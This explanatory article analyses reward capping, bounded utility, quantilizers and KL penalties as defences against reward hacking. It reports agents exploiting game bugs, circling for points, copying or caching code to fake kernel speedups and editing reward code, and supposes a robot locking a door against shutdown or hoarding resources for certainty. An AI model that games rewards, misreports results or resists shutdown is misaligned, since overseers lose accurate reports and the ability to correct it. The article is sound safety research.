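# Reward Capping as a Defence Against Reward Hacking

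## What the 2016 paper proposed and when a cap works

Reward capping is a proposed safeguard for artificial agents that learn from reward. The designer limits how much reward an agent can collect, so that it gains less by cheating. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) suggested the idea in three sentences of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The paper lists five safety problems that researchers could start to test at once, including reward hacking.

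In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in steps and receives a number, the reward, after each step. The return is the sum of the rewards over a whole task. Many systems discount rewards, so a reward counts for less the later it comes. A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses its actions. Training changes the policy to raise the expected return, which is the average return over all possible outcomes, weighted by probability.

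The running example in the 2016 paper is a fictional robot that cleans up messes in an office. Its designer wants a clean office but can't measure that directly, so the designer rewards something close to it, such as a camera image with no mess in it. The robot gets this proxy reward rather than the true reward, which would match what the designer wants. It can earn the proxy reward by cleaning the office or by closing its eyes. Closing its eyes is reward hacking, which *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) formally defined as the case where optimizing an imperfect proxy leads to poor performance on the true reward.

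### The passage on capping

Amodei and colleagues listed ten approaches to preventing reward hacking and called them all preliminary. Capping is the fifth, and the others include careful engineering of the reward code, combining several rewards, and "trip wires", which are deliberate weak points that reveal an agent willing to cheat.

Amodei and colleagues made three claims about capping. Simply limiting the maximum reward may be effective in some cases. A cap can prevent extreme strategies with a low probability and a high payoff, but it cannot stop the robot from closing its eyes. The right cap may also be hard to design, because the designer might have to limit total reward rather than the reward at each step. The paper contains no derivation of these claims and no proposed experiment on capping. The only experiments it suggests for reward hacking concern "delusion boxes", environments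 in which an agent can distort its own perception so that it appears to receive high reward. Simple arithmetic is enough to check all three claims.

### How a cap changes a gamble

Suppose that honest cleaning always yields a reward of 10, and that trying to exploit a bug in the reward code yields 10,000 with probability 1% and otherwise nothing. The attempt has an expected value of 100, so an agent that maximizes expected return will choose it over cleaning, even though it will almost always get no reward and leave the office dirty.

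With the reward capped at 10, honest cleaning still returns 10, while the exploit returns 10 with probability 1%, for an expected reward of 0.1. A looser cap also works if it is below 1,000, because the exploit's expected reward is still less than the 10 from honest cleaning.

Suppose honest work returns h for certain, a hack succeeds with probability p, and the cap c is at least h but below the hack's payoff. The capped hack then has an expected reward of p × c, so honest work is better whenever c < h/p. With h = 10 and p = 1%, any cap from 10 to just under 1,000 works, and the designer can be wrong about the value of honest work by a factor of almost 100. If the hack succeeds half the time, the cap must be below 20. If the hack always succeeds, the cap would have to be below 10, which would reduce the rewards for hacking and honest work to the same amount. No cap can therefore make closing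 its eyes the worse choice for the cleaning robot, since that pays 10 for certain, the same as honest cleaning.

A cap protects well against an unlikely exploit only if the agent has few chances to try it, because the exploit's value depends on the probability of success over the whole task. If the robot can try the bug 1,000 times in a day, the chance of at least one success is over 99.99%, and with the day's total reward capped at 10, the exploit is again worth almost exactly 10.

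Something close to the high-payoff case has occurred in practice. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, trained programs to play the Atari game Qbert, and one of them found a bug worth close to a million points. Over 30 test games its score averaged 263,242 with a standard deviation of 433,050, the pattern of an exploit that works in some games and fails in others. The programs from the two other training runs averaged about 16,700 and 5,100. Capping each game's score at 20,000 would have held the exploiting program's average to at most 20,000 and barely changed the other two.

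### Capping the step and capping the total

A per-step cap limits the reward r at each step to r' = min(r, c), where c is the limit. A total cap limits the return G, the sum of rewards over the task, to G' = min(G, C). The distinction hardly matters for an exploit that gives one large reward, but it matters a great deal for one that gives many small rewards, because each can stay below c while their sum grows large.

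Suppose the designer rewards the robot for cleaning up messes instead of for not seeing any. The robot can then make messes in order to clean them. Russell and Norvig (1995) had already warned in *Artificial Intelligence* that an agent scored by the amount of dirt it cleans up will bring in a load each morning. Say the office holds ten real messes worth 1 each, so cleaning only those returns 10, while a robot that makes its own messes earns 1 a step for 1,000 steps. A per-step cap of 1 changes nothing, because no single reward exceeds 1. Lowering the cap to 0.5 halves both returns, so making messes still returns a hundred times as much. A total cap of 10 removes the gain, because making and cleaning up messes for 1,000 steps then returns 10, the same as cleaning the real ones.

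OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a real agent of this kind. The company trained it on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the route but none for progress around the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap so that it hit them as they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored about 20% more than human players on average, and more than anyone could score by completing the course normally. Each hit earned the usual number of points, so a per-step cap would not have reduced the reward. A cap on the total could have removed the surplus, but the margin for error is small. If human players score 100 and the circling boat scores 120, a cap of 130 has no effect, and a cap of 110 still gives the boat more reward for circling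 than for racing as people do.

Total reward can also be limited without a strict cap. In *Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing* (2023), an agent meant to find dangerous situations for a mobile robot accumulated reward by repeatedly creating medium-risk situations. Extra rules for ending an episode reduced the problem but did not remove it. The researchers then scored each episode by its largest reward instead of the sum, and found no further reward hacking in those test runs.

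A total cap requires the agent to keep track of what it has already earned. Suppose one step remains under a total cap of 10, and the robot can either clean a mess for a sure 1 or try something with a 20% chance of 8. If it has earned nothing so far, the gamble is better, with an expected reward of 1.6 against 1. If it has already earned 9, it can add at most 1, so the gamble is worth only 0.2 and the robot should clean. The office may look exactly the same in both cases, so a policy whose only input is the state of the office cannot choose correctly in both.

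The designer generally can't avoid this by writing a cleverer reward for each step either. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, proved that if two per-step rewards rank all possible histories alike, then one return is the other scaled and shifted (for discount factors of 0.5 or more). The theorem doesn't strictly cover a cap on total reward, because the cap ranks all histories with returns above C equally. But they explain the result by noting that whether a gamble is worth taking can depend on how much reward the agent has already collected, and this is also true under a cap.

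The remedy is to include the running tally of reward in what the agent observes. Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, call this tally the "stock". Without discounting, the stock starts at −C, increases by each reward as it arrives, and ends at G − C. Maximizing the expected value of min(G − C, 0) is then equivalent to maximizing that of min(G, C), the capped total, because the two differ only by the constant C. Their methods can optimize this objective, and they trained a single agent to reach various chosen scores in Pong, so tracking the stock is feasible at least on that scale.

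### What must hold for a cap to work

The case for capping assumes that the hack yields more reward than honest work, that the agent hacks because of this extra reward, and that the designer knows roughly how much reward honest work can yield. The robot's 1% exploit meets all three conditions. Some hacks in language-model training presumably do too. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) found less hacking there under lower reward ceilings.

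A cap doesn't help when a hack earns no more reward than doing the task as intended, because there is no excess reward to remove. For example, a cleaning robot that closes its eyes to avoid seeing messes gets no more reward than one that cleans them up.

A hack can also attract an agent because it is easy. Much of the recent evidence comes from AI systems that write GPU kernels, small programs that run numerical operations on graphics chips, because their reward is usually a measured speedup with no natural upper limit. In early experiments for *Kevin* (2025), a small language model that was supposed to write new kernels often copied the existing reference code instead. It could rarely produce a correct kernel, so the copies were probably the only answers that earned any reward, and training reinforced them disproportionately. A cap would not have helped, because the copies would still have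 earned more than the failed attempts. Similarly, a robot too clumsy to remove a stain earns 0 by scrubbing and 10 by shutting its eyes, and with a cap of 1 it still earns more by shutting its eyes. The researchers switched to a more capable model, but saw some hacking there too.

The remaining premise, that the designer can estimate honest earnings, fails in *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026). On one kernel, the coding agents sometimes reported speedups above 1,000 times because they had stored the first answer and returned it in the later timing runs. Honest work on that kernel eventually reached 92.68 times, so a cap of 100 would have fitted it. On another kernel, honest work reached 1,101 times. A cap of 100 would have left most of that speedup unrewarded, and a cap high enough to reward it in full would have let the fake thousandfold speedup through. Luo and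 colleagues relied on explicit rules against such shortcuts.

Sometimes the designer can calculate the highest score possible without cheating. *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026), a kernel benchmark from the chip maker NVIDIA, estimates the shortest time in which the hardware could do each job, based on the arithmetic it must perform and the data it must move. Scores run from 0 to 1, with 0.5 for matching a baseline program and 1 for reaching the hardware limit. A kernel that appears to beat the limit triggers an audit. This seems a better use of the information than a cap alone, which would reduce an impossible result to the maximum score and still reward it. Even so, the benchmark's checks flagged 14.5% of the agents' submissions for reward hacking. The agents were trying to shorten running times, so the figure doesn't test how the bounded score works as an incentive, but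 it does show that a designer who knows the limit still needs to check how a program got near it.

If a designer who is unsure of the honest maximum sets the cap low, good and mediocre work may score alike. With a total cap of 3, a robot that cleans three messes and stops scores as well as one that cleans all ten. Kernel researchers have handled this trade-off differently. *CUDA-L1* (2025) sets its clipping parameter to 1.5, on the ground that a 1.5-fold speedup is already significant, and *AMDKernelVault* (2026) bounds the speed term in its reward so that timing outliers do not dominate the learning. *CompoundingKernel* (2026) instead rejects the score of Lin and colleagues as a reward because it "flattens out at high speedups". On one problem, its search climbed from 6.25 to 27.36 times the baseline speed, and with any cap below 6.25 the reward would not have risen during that climb.

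If the per-step cap is low enough, every action earns the same reward, so the agent can't hack the reward but can't learn anything from it either. Skalse and colleagues proved that if the agent may adopt any policy, including randomized ones, a proxy can be strictly unhackable only if it or the true reward is constant. Their theorem also covers rewards capped at each step, so a designer can expect a cap at most to reduce the number of hacks or weaken the agent's incentive to use them.

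### Ties between hacks and honest work

Even when a cap removes the extra reward from a hack, the hack often still ties with the intended behaviour. Under a total cap of 10, the mess-making robot and the one that cleans as intended both get 10, and the circling boat would at best have matched the racing one. An agent that maximizes return has no reason to prefer either, so its choice depends on how it breaks ties. It strictly prefers the intended behaviour only if the hack is less reliable, as the 1% exploit was, or has some other disadvantage that the reward reflects.

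The hack is often more reliable than honest work. If honest cleaning succeeds nine times in ten, its expected reward under the cap is 9, while closing the eyes earns 10. Discounting can also favour the hack, because closing the eyes earns its reward at once and cleaning takes time. To make honest work the better choice, the designer must lower the reward for the hack alone. The researchers on *Kevin* did this when their stronger model began to leave the hard part of a task in the original PyTorch code. They gave zero reward to any answer that contained PyTorch's own functional operators.

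## Bounded utility and why a capped agent may still go to extremes

A reward cap limits a signal the agent receives, whereas bounded utility limits how much the agent values what happens in the world. A utility function gives each possible outcome a number, and in the standard theory a rational agent picks the action with the highest expected utility. Utility is bounded above if no outcome's number exceeds some finite value.

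The bound can be sharp or gradual. A cleaning robot might value m cleaned messes at min(m, 10), which makes an eleventh mess worth nothing to it. Or it might value them at m/(m + 1), which approaches 1 without reaching it, so an eleventh mess is still worth about 0.008. The sharp version looks like a cap on total reward, but utility here depends on the messes the robot has really cleaned, while reward depends on its camera input and reward code. A robot that closes its eyes gets full reward under a cap but no utility under either formula. Bounded utility over real outcomes would therefore be the better safeguard, but a designer who could write it into a robot wouldn't need a proxy reward.

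### Removing the cap

The distinction matters most if the agent can alter the system that computes its reward. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) describe an agent with a "utilometer", a memory unit that measures progress towards its goal. They argue that an agent judges any change of goal by its current goal. An agent that values clean floors has no reason to raise the stored number directly, because the floors would stay dirty. If it does so anyway, its designers were wrong about its goal, which was to increase the stored number.

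Suppose the robot's goal is to maximize the stored number, and the line r' = min(r, 10) is part of the reward program. A robot that can edit the program can delete that line and store 10,000. In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter propose current-RF optimization, in which the agent scores its plans with its current reward function. The agent then gains nothing by deleting the cap, because the function it uses to score that plan still includes the cap. This protects the function but not its inputs. A robot can cover its camera without changing the code, and the current function will still give it full reward.

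An agent could come to pursue the reward signal even if nobody intended it to. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, consider an agent that must work out what its rewards are for. It may conclude that sending the reward was itself what satisfied the designer, and no observation can refute this. The agent then has an incentive to intervene in how its reward arrives. A cap doesn't help the agent reach the right conclusion, since a reward of 10 fits both this explanation and the intended one as well as a reward of 10,000 does.

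### Pascal's mugging

Philosophers have studied the unlikely exploit with a huge payoff as Pascal's mugging. In *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people if refused. The carets stand for repeated exponentiation. Even 3^^3 is 7,625,597,484,987, and 3^^^^3 is too large to picture.

Yudkowsky worried that an AI that multiplied the threat's probability by its stakes would let the threat override everything else. In Solomonoff induction, a formal version of Occam's razor, a hypothesis becomes less probable as the shortest program that describes it gets longer. A very short program can compute 3^^^^3, so the stakes can grow much faster than the probability shrinks.

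*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) illustrates the problem with manageable numbers. Pascal values each happy day at 1 util, without limit, and his wallet is worth one such day. A mugger claims to have magic powers and offers him 1,000 quadrillion happy days in exchange for the wallet. Pascal thinks the chance that the mugger will deliver is 1 in 10 quadrillion. He hands over the wallet because the offer's expected value is 100 utils and the wallet is worth only 1.

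Now suppose that no number of extra days can be worth more than a million utils to Pascal. The offer is then worth at most a million divided by 10 quadrillion, or one ten-billionth of a util, so Pascal keeps his wallet. Any bound below 10 quadrillion utils would lead him to refuse, which is the same condition, c < h/p, as for the robot's unlikely exploit. The mugger can no longer win by promising more. With a bound of a million, he would need evidence to convince Pascal that his chance of delivering is better than one in a million.

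Capping reward at min(r, c) limits gains but not losses, so it doesn't protect against the stranger in Yudkowsky's Pascal's mugging, who threatens a loss. The designer also needs to set a floor on reward.

Some rival answers need no bound. Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, propose a "many muggers" response within classical decision theory. They model it on the "many gods" objection to Pascal's wager, which is that many other possible gods might reward different conduct. Yudkowsky had already noticed a problem with answers that rely on cancellation, which is that if the probabilities don't cancel exactly, an agent with unbounded utility will act on whatever tiny difference remains. A bound makes that difference harmless, since a tiny probability multiplied by a limited value is still tiny.

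### What a bound costs

In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) illustrate the trade-off with a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket for ten years that works with probability 0.999, then for one for 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability by only 0.1%, so each looks like a good deal. After 50,000 swaps, the ticket promises 10^50,000 years but has less than one chance in 10^21 of working.

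Someone who accepts every swap is called reckless, and someone who refuses at least one, however large the gain, is called timid. The only other option is to deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. For an agent that maximizes expected value, timidity is the same as an upper bound on value, so a designer who bounds the agent's utility is choosing timidity.

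In one example, an agent with bounded utility chooses between two bets on a fair coin. Option A gives 10^10 years of happy life on heads and an hour of misery on tails. Option B gives 10^80 years of happy life on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. If the utility of 10^10 years is already close enough to the bound, the extra years in B add less utility than the extra second of misery subtracts, so the agent chooses A.

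How much a cap on utility matters depends on the task. An office has a limited number of messes, so little is lost if a cleaning robot capped at ten ignores the eleventh. But an agent that allocates medical aid, and whose utility stops rising at a million lives saved, would rather save a million people for certain than take a 99.9% chance of saving a billion.

A bound also doesn't rule out every long shot. Beckstead and Thomas describe a utopia whose recorded history is good, although a few unlikely conspiracy theories say the records are false. If the records are true, utility is already near the bound and a benefit to everyone alive adds almost nothing, whereas if they are false, utility can still rise a lot. A bounded agent may therefore prefer helping a few people only if the conspiracy theories are true to helping everyone alive only if the records are true. Once an agent has almost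 certainly succeeded, it can gain much only in the unlikely cases where something has gone wrong.

### The drive for certainty

The main objection to capping as a defence against extreme behaviour starts from the same fact. It has four premises:

1. The agent maximizes the expected value of something that has a maximum.
2. It is never completely certain of having reached that maximum.
3. Some further action would make it more certain.
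4. Nothing else it values counts against that action.

The agent therefore takes the action, and it keeps taking more like it as long as the premises hold. This is dangerous because many actions fit the third premise. Spare parts, more sensors, more computing power and control over anyone who might interfere could each raise the probability of success a little.

The best-known illustration comes from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to *Superintelligence 12*, an online reading group's summary of the argument, an agent that wants only ten paperclips, and has apparently made them, always does better by becoming more certain that there are ten than by stopping. It may use most available resources to become more certain, to people's detriment.

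Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, likewise describes a bounded agent that would "obsessively count" its paperclips. He contrasts it with a satisficer, which accepts any option whose expected utility reaches a threshold. With a threshold of nine paperclips, a satisficer is content once it is 90% sure it has made ten.

The satisficer avoids the drive for certainty, but it loses the protection against gambles. As a commenter on Armstrong's post noted, it in effect caps the expected number of paperclips, min(E[x], 9), where x is the number of paperclips and E is the expected value. A bounded agent applies the cap before taking the expected value, E[min(x, 9)]. A gamble with a 10^-100 chance of producing 10^101 paperclips has an expected yield of ten, so the satisficer would accept it, but the bounded agent values it at 9 × 10^-100, which is practically nothing.

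Armstrong himself worries that a satisficer could rewrite itself as a maximizer. A maximizer's choices yield at least as much expected utility as a satisficer's, so becoming one may be the easiest way for a self-modifying agent to reach its threshold. Another commenter gave the example of Sally, a satisficer with a threshold of nine paperclips. She enters a game show in which a coin toss decides whether she gets eight paperclips or a choice of prizes. If she wins the toss, the host offers her nine, and ten if she turns down the nine. As a satisficer she would accept the nine, so her expected total is 8.5, below her threshold. A maximizer would wait for the ten and expect nine, so she rewrites herself as one to meet the threshold.

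The example doesn't carry over to an agent with a sharp bound at nine. It values ten paperclips no more than nine, so its expected utility is 8.5 with or without the rewrite. Even for satisficers, the argument is weaker than the post's title suggests, because a satisficer that can already reach its threshold is merely indifferent to becoming a maximizer. That indifference should still concern a designer, since nothing in such an agent rules out the dangerous option.

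### When a cost stops the agent

The reply to the objection is to dispute its fourth premise. Suppose success has a utility of 1, failure has a utility of 0, and the agent starts with a 99% chance of success. One precaution would raise the chance to 99.9%, and a second would raise it to 99.99%. If taking precautions doesn't reduce utility, the agent takes both and looks for more. If each precaution reduces utility by 0.005, the agent still takes the first, because it adds 0.009 to expected utility. The second would add only 0.0009, so the agent stops at 99.9%.

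An agent with probability P of reaching a maximum worth C can gain at most C × (1 − P) from all further effort. Once every available precaution carries a penalty larger than that, the agent has no reason to take any of them. An agent without a cap has no such limit, so a fixed penalty, whether 0.005 or 5,000, stops it only if no available plan gains more than the penalty.

The cap has to be low relative to the cost. If success is worth 1,000 and each precaution still costs 0.005, the agent cuts its chance of failure tenfold four times before it stops, at a 99.9999% chance of success. Delay can also be a cost. If rewards lose 1% of their value with each step, waiting one step to raise the chance of success from 99% to 99.9% leaves the agent slightly worse off.

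But a penalty on actions only helps if it is large for the harmful ones. Suppose the designer penalises the robot for using electricity. Building a thousand spare cameras then incurs a large penalty, but locking the door so that nobody can switch the robot off takes almost no power. If success earns a reward of 1, and locking the door raises the chance of success from 99.9% to 99.95% for a penalty of 0.0001, the robot locks the door. The designer could add a penalty for locking doors, but would have to do the same for every other harmful precaution that uses little power, which is as hard as writing down the true reward.

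Outright prohibitions also have to cover the harmful act. *Absolutist AI* (Barrington, 2023) argues for training AI systems with absolute constraints, which forbid certain acts no matter how much value they would produce. A constraint that covered locking the door would stop the robot from doing so even if the lock cost nothing. But Barrington warns that constraints can have loopholes. For example, an AI that may not kill people might make their lives so miserable that they kill themselves.

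Almost any act has some chance of killing someone, so Barrington's agents round small expected violations down to zero. An agent could exploit this by splitting one forbidden act into many steps, each with a risk small enough to ignore. Barrington therefore suggests making the rounding depend on how much risk the agent has already taken. This requires a running tally, as a cap on total reward does.

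### Targets and risk aversion

Aspiration-based designs drop the first premise, that the agent maximizes anything. The agent must instead make its expected total equal a given target. This is possible whenever the target lies between the lowest and highest expected totals the agent could achieve. If one action would lead to an expected total of 6 and another to 14, an agent with a target of 10 can choose between them with a fair coin toss. An agent already on target has no reason to take another precaution, because raising its chance of success would push its expected total above the target.

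There are usually many policies that meet a given target, so the designer can use other criteria to choose a safe one. These criteria are needed because a policy can meet the target on average and still produce bad outcomes. An agent told to keep a room at an expected 20 degrees could toss a coin between 0 and 40. The agent may also still come into conflict with people. If a cleaning robot's target is to clean up an expected 9 messes out of 10, and there is an even chance that someone will switch it off before it starts, it can expect to clean up at most 5 unless it prevents the shutdown.

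In *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024) ask who should decide how cautious an AI agent is. The agent could be a proxy that copies the user's attitude to risk, or a tool whose attitude the developer sets or tightly constrains. A bound meant as a safeguard fits the tool model better, since a reckless user could raise it under the proxy model.

In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) measured current language models' attitudes to risk. In one test, models chose between a sure number of tokens and an even chance of 20 or nothing. On average, GPT-4.1 was indifferent between the gamble and a sure 7.57 tokens, and GPT-5.6 between the gamble and a sure 9.49, which the researchers count as risk neutral. Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 were more risk averse, contrary to the trend towards risk neutrality.

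Many of the newer models seem to treat the amount of a good as its utility. If they did so however large the amount, they would be open to Pascal's mugging, a weakness that a bound on utility could correct. The study can't show whether they do, because it used only even odds. Mikaelson and colleagues call for tests with very low probabilities and extreme payoffs.

Ordinary risk aversion cannot replace a bound on utility. If Pascal valued y extra days at the square root of y, the mugger would only have to offer more than 10^32 days instead of 10^16. Risk aversion can also strengthen an agent's drive for certainty. In risk-weighted expected utility theory, which Beckstead and Thomas also discuss, a cautious agent might value a chance P of success at P² instead of P. Going from 99.9% to 99.99% is then worth about 0.0018 to it, twice as much as to a risk-neutral agent. If each precaution reduced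 value by 0.001, the risk-neutral agent would stop at 99.9% and the cautious one would go on to 99.99%.

It therefore matters what the agent is cautious about. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes an agent that is cautious about anything new. Its actual rewards are between 0 and 1, but it considers rewards as low as −L possible, where L is a large number. After a long run of good rewards, it has little to gain from trying something new and a lot to lose. A trusted mentor, human or AI, takes over whenever the agent's predicted future value falls to −1 or below. If L is 999, the mentor takes over even if the agent sees only a 0.2% chance of receiving −999 forever.

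Such an agent can penalize harmful acts without a list of them, because it counts any simple kind of event that has never happened before against a plan. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if L is large enough, the agent's own optimization never causes such an event before a mentor has done so. The required L doubles with each additional bit needed to describe the event.

The guarantee covers a catastrophe only if the mentors never cause one themselves. The agent is also an idealization that no computer could run exactly. It avoids harmless novelties as well as harmful ones, including achievements beyond its mentors' abilities. It might also build a successor without the same constraints, and a mentor who later took over could be unable to stop that successor.

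## Capping compared with quantilization

A cap creates ties between actions but doesn't determine how the agent chooses among them. A quantilizer chooses at random. Jessica Taylor proposed the design in *Quantilizers* (2016) as an alternative to agents that maximize expected utility.

To build a quantilizer, the designer starts with a base probability distribution over actions that seems fairly safe, such as how often people would take each action. The agent ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the top ones that together have base probability q, and picks one of these at random in proportion to its base probability. For example, a cleaning robot built as a 1% quantilizer could take records of how people clean offices, rank those ways of cleaning by proxy reward, and pick one at random from the top 1%. With q = 1 the robot just imitates people, and as q shrinks towards 0 it becomes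 a maximizer over the things people might do.

### The guarantee

Let D(a) be the base probability of action a, and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer takes it. The kept actions have a total base probability of q, so the quantilizer divides each one's probability by q to make them sum to 1. An action that straddles the cut-off gets only part of D(a)/q, and the remaining actions get zero. So Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q for every action.

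Let h(a) be the harm an action does, which is never negative. The quantilizer's expected harm is the sum of Q(a) × h(a) over all actions. This is at most 1/q times the base distribution's expected harm, which is the sum of D(a) × h(a). If people cleaning an office have a one in a million chance of causing a serious accident, a 1% quantilizer has at most a one in 10,000 chance. This limit holds even if the designer doesn't know which actions cause accidents. The risk reaches the limit only if all of those actions rank in the top 1%, which is a realistic worry because hacks tend to score well.

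According to *New paper*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's summary of Taylor's work, no strategy with the same limit on harm does better than a quantilizer. If a strategy made some action more than 1/q times as likely as in the base distribution D, it would break the limit whenever that action was the only harmful one. A quantilizer does as well as the limit allows by giving each action, from the best down, its maximum probability of D(a)/q until the probabilities sum to 1.

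Altair's *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?* asks why an agent shouldn't also exclude the highest-scoring actions if those are the worst hacks. For example, it could sample only between the 90th and 99th percentiles. But this makes each remaining action 11 times as likely as in the base distribution, compared with 10 times for the whole top tenth, so the worst-case limit gets looser while expected utility falls. According to one reply, cutting off the top can still be optimal if the designer knows that the proxy becomes less accurate at high scores.

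### When a capped agent is a quantilizer

A capped agent can be a quantilizer, depending on how it breaks ties. Suppose the reward r of each action is certain and the agent maximizes min(r, c). It is then indifferent among all actions with r of at least c. If it chooses among them by sampling from the base distribution, it is a quantilizer whose q is the probability that an action drawn from that distribution earns at least c. If people earn 10 or more on 5% of days, a cap of 10 gives q = 5% and multiplies expected harm by at most 20. If they earn 15 or more on only 0.1% of days, a cap of 15 could multiply it by 1,000.

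Setting either the reward threshold (the cap) or q therefore determines the other. Setting q is easier when the honest maximum is unknown. In the experiments by Luo and colleagues, for example, honest work sped up one GPU kernel so much more than another that no single cap suited both. A threshold at the top 1% of expert programmers' results would adjust to each kernel, if the designer had such results to sample from.

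Breaking ties in any other way loses the guarantee. For example, a robot that picks the quickest of the tied actions will close its eyes every time, even if people cleaning an office almost never do.

Uncertain rewards also remove the guarantee, because exact ties become rare and the agent again picks the plan with the highest expected capped reward, however strange it is. The designer can restore the random choice by accepting any plan whose expected capped reward is at least, say, 9.9 out of 10, and sampling from those plans according to the base distribution, which again makes the agent a quantilizer. An ordinary satisficer has the same kind of threshold but may pick any plan that meets it.

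### Corrupted rewards

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues studied agents whose observed reward is wrong in some states (situations the agent can be in). All rewards, true and observed, lie between 0 and 1, so reward is already capped at each step. The researchers measured regret, which is how much less true reward an agent gets than one that knows the environment.

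If any state's reward may be wrong in any way, no agent can do well in every case. Everitt and colleagues therefore made the problem easier:

- Only a limited number of states are corrupt.
- The agent can get from any state to any other, and can stay wherever it likes.
- High rewards are common. At least half of the states that might be corrupt have a true reward of 0.5 or more, at least a tenth have 0.9 or more, and so on.

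Even so, they proved that an ordinary reward-maximizing agent can have an average regret per step of 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of states that might be corrupt. With 1,000 such states, that is 0.999, almost the worst possible. The agent finds a corrupt state with an observed reward of 1 and stays there. An agent that treats observed reward only as evidence about true reward can do just as badly, because it can't tell which states are corrupt.

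The quantilizing agent visits every state, picks one at random from those with an observed reward above a threshold, and stays there. In this setting, it acts like an agent that caps rewards at the threshold and breaks ties at random. Suppose one of 1,000 states is corrupt. The best threshold is then about 0.968, and at least 32 states reach it. At worst, one of the 32 is corrupt and has a true reward of 0, so the agent can expect a true reward of at least 0.968 × 31/32, or about 0.94. Its regret is at most about 0.06.

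The researchers acknowledge that an agent usually can't earn high rewards by staying in one state, so their general version chooses among policies rather than states. It has to make sure that these policies get their rewards from different states, or it might choose at random among a thousand routes to the same corrupt state. The guarantee is much weaker if the agent spends most of its time travelling between rewards.

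They tested the simple version in a small gridworld, where an agent moves between tiles. Goal tiles had a true reward of 0.9, empty tiles had 0.1, and one corrupt tile had an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0. The table shows the average true reward after a million steps, over 100 runs. Q-learning is a standard reinforcement learning method. The ranges for the quantilizer cover thresholds of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8.

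| Goal tiles | Q-learning | Quantilizer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.05 to 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.50 to 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.009 | 0.67 to 0.77 |

The number of goal tiles matters because the quantilizer can't distinguish them from the corrupt tile. With four goal tiles, a random choice among the five high-reward tiles lands on a goal tile four times in five, so the expected true reward is 0.72. With one goal tile, it does so only half the time, so the expected true reward is 0.45, and the measured results were even lower. Individual runs also varied widely because an agent that settled on the corrupt tile stayed there.

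A cap of 0.9 would have made the corrupt tile tie with the goal tiles. An agent that broke ties at random would then have had the same odds as the quantilizer, but one that chose the nearest tied tile could have ended up on the corrupt one every time.

### Capped rewards and the KL penalty

Developers of language models often use a softer limit of the same kind. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model, a network trained on people's judgements, scores the language model's outputs. Training maximizes this score minus a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, usually the language model as it was before RLHF. The penalty is a weight β times the KL divergence, the sum over all outputs x of π(x) × log(π(x)/π₀(x)), where π is the new policy and π₀ is the reference.

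The policy that maximizes this objective is

π(x) = π₀(x) × exp(r(x)/β) / Z,

where Z is the average of exp(r/β) under the reference policy and makes the probabilities sum to 1. If all rewards lie between 0 and c, then exp(r/β) is at most exp(c/β) and Z is at least 1. No output can therefore become more than exp(c/β) times as likely as before. By the same argument as for the quantilizer, expected harm grows by at most that factor, so q corresponds to exp(−c/β).

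With c = 10 and β = 2, the factor is at most 148. Halving the cap reduces this limit to 12, and doubling the cap raises it to 22,026. If rewards have a cap but no floor, Z can be less than 1, and the limit becomes exp((c − m)/β), where m is the reference policy's average reward. This formula can also give a tighter limit when there is a floor, so if the reference policy averages 6, a cap of 10 limits the factor to 7.4.

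Without a cap, the KL penalty can fail completely. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the proxy reward as true utility plus an error, and examines the case where the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential. The paper proves that if rewards under the reference policy are heavy-tailed, some policies have an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy. Such a policy may be no more useful than the reference policy.

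For example, suppose the reference policy gets a reward above t with probability 1/t², so its reward exceeds a million once in 10¹² outputs. A new policy raises this frequency to once in 100,000. That adds at least 10 to its average reward, but the KL divergence is only about 0.00015, because the policy behaves almost as before on the other 99,999 outputs. If those rare rewards come from errors, the average true utility has hardly changed.

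With rewards capped at 100, the same change would add at most 0.001. To gain about 10, the policy would have to earn the maximum on about 10% of outputs, which would raise the KL divergence to about 0.6, thousands of times as much as that change does. Kwa and colleagues likewise say that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophic case. But the bound must apply to each reward, because if the designer bounds only the average, the policy can still reach the bound through very rare, enormous rewards.

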